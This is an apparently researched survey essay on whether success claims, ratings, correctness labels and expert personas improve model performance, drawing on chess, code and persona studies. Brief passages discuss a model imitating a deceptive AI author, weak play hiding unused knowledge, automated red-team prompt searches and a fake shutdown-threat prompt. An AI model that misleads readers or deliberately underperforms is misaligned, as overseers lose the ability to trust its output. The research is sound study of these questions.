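A numerical target can be rare or impossible. When a claim describes a text, its rarity also affects what kind of author the model infers, as in the argument about the genius with an IQ of 9000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to requests for work beyond human ability. It treats a language model as a predictor of what text exists in the world, so a request for better work conditions the model on a less likely observation, and the model has to infer how such a text could have come about.

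For example, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from an AI system.

The likely author can change quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a very capable AI writes one in 1,000 documents on some topic and people write the rest. A good answer appears in 10% of the human documents and 50% of the AI ones. If the prompt asks for a good answer, the probability that an AI wrote the document is only 0.5%. If the prompt instead asks for an answer that appears in one in a million human documents and one in ten AI documents, that probability rises to 99%.

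Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned about safety. If the model imitates an AI that tries to mislead its readers, the answer could be dangerous even if the model is not especially capable. But their argument also includes several reasons to expect worse answers. The model might treat the text as fiction or parody. It might recognize the claim as a prompt and continue with a longer prompt. Or it might accurately predict that a text with an ambitious title won't achieve what the title claims.

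The last of these happened when Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem." (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) The model replied that there was no single solution. When they suggested a research organization by adding "ARC Technical Report" before the title, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They point out that this may not be the model's best attempt at a solution, since they had asked for a document that claims to solve the problem.

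One of their suggestions is to ask for less. A user could write a list of increasingly demanding claims, measure performance with each, and stop when it no longer improves. They think asking for too much will often still bring out the most that the model can do, but will make the model more likely to predict an AI author without any gain in ability. This predicted effect is milder than the collapse of RvS and closer to the behavior of the Decision Transformer.

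### Work that no human author has done

The argument applies best to base models. Hubinger and colleagues think many models with further training may also work as predictors, but they are unsure about models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct result no matter who would have written it, so the model also trains on its own successes, including solutions that no person ever wrote. A target beyond all human work may be well within this new data. By 2026, AI models had proved mathematical theorems that no person had been able to prove, so the best author in the training text clearly doesn't limit what a model can do.

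An assistant also doesn't need to infer how an extraordinary document came to exist, because a user can state a problem and training has rewarded the model for solving problems. Even a pure predictor could reach a less sinister explanation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might infer a world in which research is further along, which would make an advanced answer less surprising.

This reply seems right about ability, but it doesn't show that a claim of superhuman quality helps. A model that can prove a new theorem needs the statement of the theorem. Telling it that the proof below surpasses all human mathematics adds no useful information, and a claim that describes easily faked features could still do harm.

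The reply also resolves only part of the safety concern. One common form of reinforcement learning penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, and Hubinger and colleagues count this as another way to condition a predictor. On that view, a model that does superhuman work is predicting an AI author, and we can't infer from the quality of the work what else that author would do.

An experiment could separate these accounts by using problems with checkable answers and adding claims that range from competent work to work beyond any human. If the model infers an author from the claim, scores should start to fall once no believable author could have produced the claimed work, and they should fall more in a base model than in its assistant version. If post-training has made the claim irrelevant, the assistant's scores should stay flat. Some of the problems should have answers that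 are easy to fake, because an assistant that ignores empty praise might still take a shortcut like the one in the constant-time median example.

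## Models trained on measured skill and success

When a success claim leaves a model's score unchanged, it is hard to tell whether the model did not use the claim or could not have done better. The two explanations are easier to distinguish when the training data include measurements, such as a player's rating or the result of running a program against tests.

Chess has the best measurements of skill. The Elo system calculates a player's rating from results against other rated players, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%. Chess engines judge moves more accurately than people do. Researchers can therefore separately measure the strength of the player a model is imitating and the quality of the model's own moves.

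### A skill estimate inside a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small GPT-style networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned only to predict the next character. Their input included no board, rules or player ratings. Even so, 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal, and it usually beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

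A model can predict moves more easily if it estimates the players' skill. To test whether the larger network does this, Karvonen trained a simple classifier on its internal state partway through a game. The classifier distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same test on a network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the signal is available without training the network, but much of it comes from training.

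Karvonen then averaged the network's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector, which points from weak play to strong play. Adding it to the internal state while the network plays should make the network predict moves as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

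The networks played Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position and from positions reached after 20 random moves. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
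| Larger, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

For the larger network, adding the vector was worth about 23 rating points in normal games and about 230 after random moves.

The likely reason is that strong players don't open a game with 20 random moves, so the network correctly predicts more bad chess after such an opening. Karvonen checked this by running the skill classifier on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The vector overrode that estimate and restored much of the network's ability.

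In normal games there was little to override, because the network was already trained to imitate players better than itself. The training games had an average rating of 1,690, while the network's 69.6% score against Stockfish's weakest setting (about 1,300) corresponds to a rating of roughly 1,440.

The vector recovered only about half of the win rate lost after the random moves. The positions may simply have been unfamiliar, and random moves also leave one side ahead by chance, which pulls any win rate toward 50%. Karvonen reports the best of several settings for the vector, which matters more for the 2.7-point gain than for the 26.5-point gain. A vector computed instead from the classifier's weights did almost as well for the larger network after random moves (42.2%).

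This experiment shows that the model had the ability, but not that a prompt could have elicited it, because adding a vector to a model's internal state is a much more direct intervention than prompting it.

### What a weak setting leaves intact

The chess model Maia-2 takes a position and both players' ratings and predicts the move a person at that level would make, including mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether it plays badly at low ratings because it encodes less information about the position or because it makes less use of the information it encodes.

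One dataset contains about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but switches to the engine's best move at some higher rating and stays with it. With only the rating changed, Maia-2 found the best move in these positions 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

They then listed 172 facts about a position that a program can check exactly, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. For each rating, they trained a separate classifier to detect each fact from Maia-2's internal state. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical fact it varied by about half a percentage point across ratings. Classifiers trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So when Maia-2 leaves a piece hanging at a low rating, its internal state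 usually still encodes that the piece is under attack.

Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, to pick the best move. Accuracy in the lowest band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only internal states from the highest rating, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. A linear layer can only reweight what the internal state already contains, so the internal states at the low rating contained the information needed to choose the better move.

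The researchers got the 82.8% by training a separate last layer for each of 71 facts and testing it on positions where that fact decides the best move. On positions where other facts decided the best move, these layers did worse on average than the original one in every band but the lowest. Each layer was in effect specialized for a fact chosen in advance, and none is a generally stronger player. A milder intervention, which amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact without retraining any of Maia-2, raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when random features were amplified.

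Jiao and colleagues say their results don't establish that language models work the same way as Maia-2, or that a weak answer means a model is deliberately hiding something. Maia-2 has a dedicated input for the rating, and its training tied each rating to real moves by players at that level. A language model told to act like a novice has no such input, and no one has a complete list of what it should know. The 172 facts are all visible on the current board, so they don't measure planning several moves ahead.

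The result is limited even for chess because it covers only positions that Maia-2 solves at a high rating. It therefore can't show how often weak play comes from unused knowledge and how often from missing knowledge. The same question is open when a language model omits the even-length case from the median function.

### When the rating is right and the ability is missing

Allie, another chess model trained on human games, shows what happens when a user asks for more skill than the model has. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games, each preceded by the two players' ratings. A separate token for every possible rating would have had too few examples, and the model would have had no way to tell that 1500 is close to 1505. They used two learned tokens instead, "weak" for a rating of 500 and "strong" for 3000, and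 blended them:

rating token = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − rating)/2500

The token for a rating of 1750 is an even mix of weak and strong, and the token for 2500 is one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong. Nearby ratings get nearly identical tokens, so training on games at one rating also helps the model at similar ratings.

Maia (the predecessor of Maia-2) and four versions of Allie then played a total of 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Allie was about evenly matched with players rated below 2100 when its rating was set to its opponent's. The table shows how well it played against opponents rated 2500.

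| Version of Allie | Level of play against 2500-rated opponents |
| --- | --- |
| Samples a move from its predictions | 2136 |
| Always plays its likeliest move | 2260 |
| Looks ahead by the same amount every move | 2318 |
| Looks ahead further when a person would think longer | 2528 |

All four versions had a rating input of about 2500, so the rating can't explain the differences between them. Allie was trained on games by players at that level, but it couldn't match their play without search. Strong players calculate ahead at critical moments. A network that chooses a move in one step can't do this, and search added that calculation. The rating input worked well for every level that Allie could already play, but it could do little to elicit stronger play than that.

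### The gap between imitated and actual skill

These chess results suggest that conditioning on success closes the gap between the skill a model is imitating and the skill it has. After random moves, Karvonen's network imitated players much weaker than itself, so the skill vector had a large gap to close. In normal games there was almost no gap. Allie's rating input specified a 2500-rated player, but Allie alone didn't have that skill.

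Chess offers ways other than conditioning to find out what skill a model has, so the rule is not circular. The 69.6% score in normal games was evidence of the larger network's ability before anyone added a vector, and retraining the last layer showed what Maia-2's weak settings could support.

Suppose a model writes the median function correctly 70% of the time when the surrounding code is clean and 40% when it is sloppy, and that 70% is the best it can do. A good label could then raise its success rate by up to 30 points in the sloppy file and not at all in the clean one. The gain may be smaller because it also depends on how the model responds to the label. A model's skill includes any ability to recognize right answers that it doesn't normally use while writing, so with perfect recognition its maximum success rate would be 100%.

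This limit doesn't apply to lowering performance, because a model can imitate someone far weaker than itself. Subtracting the vector cut the larger network's win rate in normal games from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the rate by less than three points. Similarly, the small language model that Luo and colleagues trained on comments gained about five points from a favorable comment and lost more than 46 from a very unfavorable one.

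### Tagging text as good or bad

Language models can learn from measured labels too. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the text and its markers. To generate text, they started the output with the "good" marker.

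In one experiment, the scorer was a classifier that detects offensive comments. Text the model wrote after the "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training. The gap rule explains this large reduction. Even a small model can write inoffensive sentences, and it writes offensive ones only because some of its training text is offensive. Politeness is also easy to recognize partway through a sentence.

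In another experiment, the markers recorded whether each line of Python followed the official style guide. The model trained with these markers broke the style rules less often than the model with ordinary training, but it solved fewer programming problems. The markers measured style, and well-formatted code can still be wrong. For example, the model might write a well-formatted median function that fails on every list of even length.

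The markers themselves may also have hurt performance. Korbak and colleagues estimated general ability partly by comparing each model's predictions with GPT-3's on text that GPT-3 had written. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) conjectures that the tagged models did worse on this measure because GPT-3's text has no markers, which makes it unfamiliar to a model that has always seen them.

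The labels worked best when they were present throughout training. In an experiment on leaking personal information, the leak score was 0.0013 when the model trained with labels from the start, 0.0018 when they were added only for the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they were added only for the last tenth. A model has had no such training on a phrase that a user invents for a prompt.

### Correct and incorrect programs

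AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, had a label much closer to a success claim. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained it on contest problems and programs that people had submitted. Each problem had about 920 submissions on average, of which a little over a third were correct. During training, a line above the problem read "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION", depending on whether the submission that followed was correct. On new problems, the line always read "CORRECT SOLUTION".

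The same header contained a rating from 800 to 3500, which measured the problem's difficulty, not the programmer's skill. Li and colleagues found that low ratings generally gave better results than high ones, although high ratings worked relatively better on hard problems.

The researchers compared versions of a model with about a billion parameters to measure the effect of the correctness label. The model wrote many programs for each problem, and the system discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement and submitted up to ten of the rest.

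| Programs written per problem | Problems solved without the label | Problems solved with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The gain is large when the model samples 1,000 programs and within the margin of error when it samples 100,000 or more. The labeled version reached correct programs in fewer attempts, but the unlabeled version could solve almost as many problems given enough attempts, as we would expect if the labels elicited ability the model already had.

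The table doesn't isolate the line's effect, because the labeled version was also trained to predict whether each submission was correct. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues took models trained with the label and changed only the line in the prompt. Removing it made the results slightly, but not significantly, worse. Changing it to "INCORRECT SOLUTION" lowered the share of problems solved with ten submissions, but the share for which the models wrote at least one correct program stayed about the same. They suggest that the "INCORRECT SOLUTION" line may have led to more programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones.

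So even a real label, checked by tests and present throughout this stage of training, did little when added to the prompt. A plausible reason is that contestants make serious attempts, so a failed program may differ from a correct one by a single missed case. To use the label, the model would have to notice that case while writing, and the label doesn't give it that ability.

The header also listed approaches, and these had a larger effect, at least on one problem about prime numbers. The model solved it 29 times in 2,048 attempts with "number theory" in the header, compared with 9 times with "brute force". Across many problems, however, listing the correct approaches worked no better than listing random ones that changed with every attempt, so variety seems to have helped as much as a correct hint.

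### Why a trained label is better evidence

AlphaCode's prompt includes "CORRECT SOLUTION" before anyone has tested the program it will write, so the label is as unfounded at that point as anything a user might type. But in AlphaCode's training data, the label depended on a program's results, so programmers couldn't earn it by claiming success. The same words are only a claim when typed to a model without that training. AlphaCode's training label is much like the trusted marker that commenters proposed in reply to Nardo.

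The effect of a label also depends on what it measures, as the earlier example with experts, ordinary authors and boasters shows. If a test marks answers as correct, experts, who are 10% of the authors, will have written 15% of the marked answers, ordinary authors 80% and boasters 5%. A model that used the mark on one answer only to infer its author would raise its accuracy from 60% to 63%, no higher than with a modest claim. A measured rating that identified the author as an expert would raise it to 90%, the accuracy of the experts.

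One success is weak evidence of skill compared with a chess rating, which summarizes many games. This may partly explain why ratings change Maia-2's play so much and why AlphaCode's label had so little effect. A label on a single answer can have more effect only if the model can also recognize what makes that answer right.

A trained label can still mislead if the measurement is poor. Li and colleagues checked programs their model had written, one for each of 50 problems, that passed the original contest tests available to them. They found that 62% were wrong, so a label based on those tests would have meant only that a program passed a few tests. They cut the share of wrong programs to 4% by generating extra tests and dropping poorly tested problems, although many of the accepted programs were still too slow.

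The rest of the prompt can also outweigh the label. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that elicit bad behavior. Models trained with markers resisted producing offensive text and personal information better than the ordinary model did, but their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds. A trained label is also unreliable when it names a level of success that never occurred in the training data.

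### Keeping the label honest

A label can also go out of date, because it describes what the model used to write. Luo and colleagues' method deals with this by collecting new comments. The model writes answers with a favorable comment in the prompt, a judge comments on what it actually wrote, and the model trains on the answers paired with the judge's comments. If the model writes a bad answer when prompted for a good one, that answer enters the next round with an unfavorable comment, so favorable comments stay paired with good answers.

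Luo and colleagues also hope that written comments will help when wholly good answers are rare. One program might be correct but redundant, and another compact but full of typos. A model that learns from both comments might be able to write a program that is correct and compact, much as an image generator can draw a surfing banana without having been trained on a picture of one. However, this method depends on the judge's comments being accurate. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a model trained to use critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

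Robotics now uses the same idea. *π∗0.6* (2025) trains a robot-control model on both good and bad actions, with an extra input that marks whether each action had a high advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is expected to turn out than what the robot usually does in that situation. This comparison keeps actions from looking good just because the robot started in an easy position.

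The paper also gives a way to strengthen the label:

new probability ∝ P(action) × [P(action | good) / P(action)]^β

Setting β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. In the earlier median example, raising β from 1 to 3 increases the share of attempts that open with the even-length check from 47% to 91%, and the overall success rate from 43% to 66%. A user with access to a language model's probabilities could strengthen a typed claim in the same way, but this would amplify whatever the claim makes more likely, including boastfulness.

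*DistAL* (2026) gives a robot model a label of this kind as ordinary text, adding "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the end of the instruction. It sets the threshold so that 30% of the labels are positive. A user could type the same words to any chatbot, but its training would not have linked them to results.

Even with that training, the words may have little effect. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that methods like these lose information in two places. One is the labeling, where earlier methods estimate a score for each of two moments in a recording, subtract one score from the other and apply a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can flip the label. ALIGN trains a network to predict the label directly from the two moments. On recordings of a robot stacking bowls, it identified 79% of the moments that deserved a positive label, compared with 71%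 for the earlier methods, with about the same precision.

The other place for the label is inside the robot model, where ALIGN feeds it into every layer of the part that plans movement. A label written as text has to pass through the part that handles language first. Each robot learned from 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 full of mistakes and retries. ALIGN succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts at stacking bowls and 17 of 30 at hanging a key, compared with 17 and 10 for the best earlier method. These are small samples, and the labels mostly reflect progress through the task, which isn't quite the same as the quality of an action.

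Wang and colleagues also switched the label from positive to negative while holding everything else fixed. The switch changed the planned movement less consistently when the label was given as text than when it was fed directly into the movement layers. Robots given the label as text also generally succeeded less often.

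## What expert personas do to chat models

If post-training has already closed most of the gap between the skill an assistant imitates and the skill it has, telling it "You are a world-class expert" should improve its accuracy only a little. A low-skill persona could still reduce its accuracy a lot.

Personas are also likely to affect a model's style more than its knowledge. If a model never learned the right dose of a drug, telling it to answer as a cardiologist won't supply that dose.

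### Early gains and written reasoning

The first studies seemed to find much larger benefits. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) tested the June 2023 version of ChatGPT on 12 sets of reasoning problems. On one set, which asked for the last letters of several words joined together, accuracy rose from 23.8% with the question alone to 84.2% with a prompt that cast the model as an excellent teacher. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it rose from 53.5% to 63.8%.

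Written reasoning probably explains most of this. On the last-letter task, the model without a persona immediately answered "saznln" for the words "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian". With the teacher prompt, it went through the words one at a time and answered "sann". The persona raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on the three of 12 sets where ChatGPT didn't write out its steps unprompted, and by 3 points on the nine where it did. Adding "Let's think step by step" worked better than the persona on two of those three sets, but the persona did better on the last-letter task and on AQuA.

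The prompts also contained more than praise. The teacher prompt explained the last-letter task and included a reply accepting the role. The researchers had picked that reply from several the model wrote.

In another early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) found that models answered better when given the persona of an expert in the right field than in the wrong one. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, list this among the studies that lacked a comparison with no persona, so the difference could have come entirely from the wrong experts doing worse. Their review covers 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and 15 tested only OpenAI models, often without saying which version.

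Not all early results were positive. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put personas in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The personas didn't improve accuracy across four model families and 2,410 factual questions. Recalling a fact usually takes few written steps, so a prompt that mainly brings out reasoning would help little with these questions.

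*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still reports large gains, of up to 44 percentage points, from combining expert roles with a request for step-by-step thinking. Most of the 20 models tested were small, and none was trained specifically to reason.

The largest gain from a persona may be a scoring error. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions where guessing among five options gives 20%, Gemma3-12B scored 20.9% without a persona and 67.3% with one. But it solved 86.2% of grade-school arithmetic problems without a persona and 87.4% with one, so it should do much better on algebra than guessing. The scoring program took the first thing in a reply that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have misread the replies to the prompt without a persona. Some scores fell with a persona, such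 as Phi-4's on a science quiz, which dropped from 73.2% to 40.0%.

GPT-4.1, one of the larger models in the study, gained 2 points on AQuA and 15 on the science quiz, and lost 1 on the arithmetic problems. "Let's think step by step" alone also produced more than half of the 15-point gain.

### Hard questions with known answers

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful accuracy test so far. The researchers gave six models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the relevant field score about 65%. They also used 300 ten-option questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, because answers to hard questions often vary between attempts.

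The expert prompts described a world-class expert in a named field, such as physics or law. Other prompts described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

No expert persona reliably helped any model on GPQA Diamond, even when its field matched the question's. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models got no significant gain from any expert persona, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The low-skill personas did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the four-year-old persona also lowered GPT-4o's. These results fit the prediction well.

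Two of the gains were exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, all five expert personas helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. But the five gains share one baseline, so anything that lowered the model's accuracy only in the baseline would produce all of them. More strangely, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond with a young-child persona. Basil and colleagues consider both results quirks of particular models. The study made dozens of comparisons, so one odd result like the second could easily be chance.

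Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed in an unusual way, by declining to answer. With an expert persona from the wrong field, it declined in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually citing a lack of expertise. A real economist might well decline a question about organic chemistry, so these refusals fit the persona. The model's score with such a persona is therefore a poor measure of how well it can answer chemistry questions.

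The study's conclusion is limited because its standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant." It therefore compared mild praise with stronger praise, and adding praise to a prompt that has none might have an effect that strengthening existing praise doesn't. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the study, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people expected personas to help when chatbots first appeared but that "it matters less today."

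### Losses in small models

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that even well-matched expert personas can lower accuracy. On MMLU, an older test of 57 subjects with four options per question, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician," and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

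The results varied widely between models. The table gives MMLU accuracy and the average score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part writing and problem-solving tasks. Another language model graded the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. "Any persona" is the average over all 12 personas in the study, including a critic and a safety monitor.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched persona | MMLU, any persona | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, matched persona |
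| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

A matched expert persona did about two points better than the average persona on Qwen2.5-7B, but about the same or slightly worse elsewhere. Most of the drop in performance therefore came from using a persona at all.

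The personas seem to have disturbed something other than Llama's knowledge. Its accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had no expert persona that fit those questions, so they used a description of a capable, helpful assistant. The same description lowered Llama's accuracy on miscellaneous subjects by only about six points. Deleting Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona also lowered its overall accuracy by four points.

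The scoring method may explain this. Hu and colleagues showed the model five solved examples and then compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D, without having it write an answer. A persona might make the model more likely to start with a sentence, or to favor one letter, without affecting the answer it would write for a user. The MMLU losses are good evidence that personas change these probabilities, but much weaker evidence that they make a chatbot's written answers less accurate.

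The writing results are mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, a matched persona raised the score for science explanations by 0.60 points and lowered the coding score by 0.65. The paper also reports a gain of 0.65 for extracting information from text, although its main results table shows only 0.20. Each category has just ten questions, and the coding score with the persona has a margin of ±1.0, so the drop in coding may be noise. On Mistral-7B, matched personas lowered the score in every category, including writing and role-play. This doesn't fit the prediction that personas mainly improve style.

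One of Mistral's errors illustrates such a loss. Without a persona, the model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, since only a double one gives less. With the persona of a rigorous mathematician, it counted nine outcomes below 3.

A safety-monitor persona had the clearest benefit. When the system prompt described one, the model refused 70.9% of jailbreak attempts on one test, up from 53.2%. The persona increased a behavior that post-training has already taught most assistants.

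The last two models in the table were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Almost any persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science explanations. R1-Llama's reasoning score was 5.35 without a persona, 6.35 with the matched expert and 6.24 with the average persona. Hu and colleagues think any long, structured prompt brings out the reasoning these models learned in training, so the expertise itself adds very little.

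All five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and were at least a year old when the study appeared. The grader, Qwen3-32B, is also fairly small, and a model that grades science explanations may reward a confident, well-organized answer more than a correct one.

### Names and favorite colors

If a persona works by describing a skilled author, details unrelated to skill shouldn't matter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some prompts used an expert persona, while others only gave the model a name or said "Your favorite color is green."

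The irrelevant details lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The study's main measure takes the worst result from 12 names or six colors, so it overstates the typical effect, but the details also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no less sensitive. An instruction to ignore irrelevant details helped the models with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse.

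Expert personas did better than the names and colors. They helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with one type and got worse on none. With another type, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

Only narrow specialist personas produced a significant average gain. The researchers created these by having another model read each question and name a suitable expert, for example in "properties of the ceiling function." Such a persona contains information about the question's topic and may suggest a method, much like the "number theory" label in AlphaCode's prompt, so the gain may come from this hint. The "expert in math" persona, which gives almost no hint, had no significant effect on average.

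Giving the persona more education did help slightly. Each step from an uneducated person to a graduate added about 0.7 points, or 3.5 points over the whole scale. The author account predicts the direction of this effect, but it doesn't explain why the name Gustavo would make a model worse at algebra.

### Deeper answers, broken instructions

Most people who assign a role to a chatbot want advice, a plan or a document, and multiple-choice tests can miss how the role changes such responses. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a role and made a copy of each without it. They added the same checkable instructions to both versions, such as a word count or a required closing phrase, and compared the answers of eight models, including some of the leading ones from early 2026.

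| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in following exact instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 points | −20.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |

"Expert depth" means that an answer sets sensible priorities and deals with trade-offs and unusual cases. One request asked for Python code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding only the words "as a data scientist" raised the depth score from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The new answer dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model evidently had this medical knowledge already but left it out without the persona. The persona therefore changed more than the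 tone, though this is one example that the researchers chose.

The main judge of depth was Qwen3.5-397B, and the Qwen models showed the largest gains. But judges from three other companies also found the answers with personas deeper when they rated a sample, and the gain remained after adjusting for length. It is unclear whether personas made the answers more correct, because the measured effect was positive or negative depending on the judge.

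The decline in instruction following is more certain, since a program checked compliance and every model got worse. Compliance fell more for instructions about content than for those about outer format. Answers with personas also contained more unsupported statistics, names and citations. This difference disappeared after adjustment for length, so it seems to come from the answers being longer.

Hu and colleagues concluded that personas help models follow formats. The two findings are compatible if a grader scoring general quality gives well-structured answers high marks even when they break the exact rules.

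Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off with GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions. A simple expert prompt raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 out of 5 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. The more detailed role prompts did slightly better than no persona on requests for advice, where caution is useful, and worse on requests for explanations. A language model judged these answers too.

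### Rewards, threats and encouragement

Some users promise a chatbot money or threaten it. If that improved its answers, it would suggest that assistants have abilities they don't normally use but that the right prompt can elicit. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, tested eight such prompt additions on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The prompts offered tips of up to a trillion dollars or threatened to punch the model or kick a puppy if it got the answer wrong. None had a consistent effect across models.

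One prompt was a fake email saying that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time. It lowered the scores of Gemini models because they discussed the email instead of answering the question. Another prompt told a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment and called the model an expert. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by almost 10 points. But that model also improved with all five expert personas in the study by Basil and colleagues, including those from the wrong field, so it may just do better on these questions when certain kinds of extra text come before them.

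Meincke and colleagues also report that changing the prompt raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions by as much as 36 percentage points. Much of this could be noise. When a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard error of 14 points. If the swings come from single models, a 36-point swing is about two and a half standard errors, and the study made thousands of such comparisons.

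Promises of payment affect newer models no more strongly. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight short tasks from economics experiments, such as adding numbers or solving small sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.6% with a promise of $0.50 per correct answer and 68.6% when the prompt described the model as a human participant. Each average rests on 3,680 answers, so an overall effect of more than about two points is unlikely. However, the models already solved several of the tasks nearly every time, and a cap of 2,048 tokens per answer left little room for extra reasoning.

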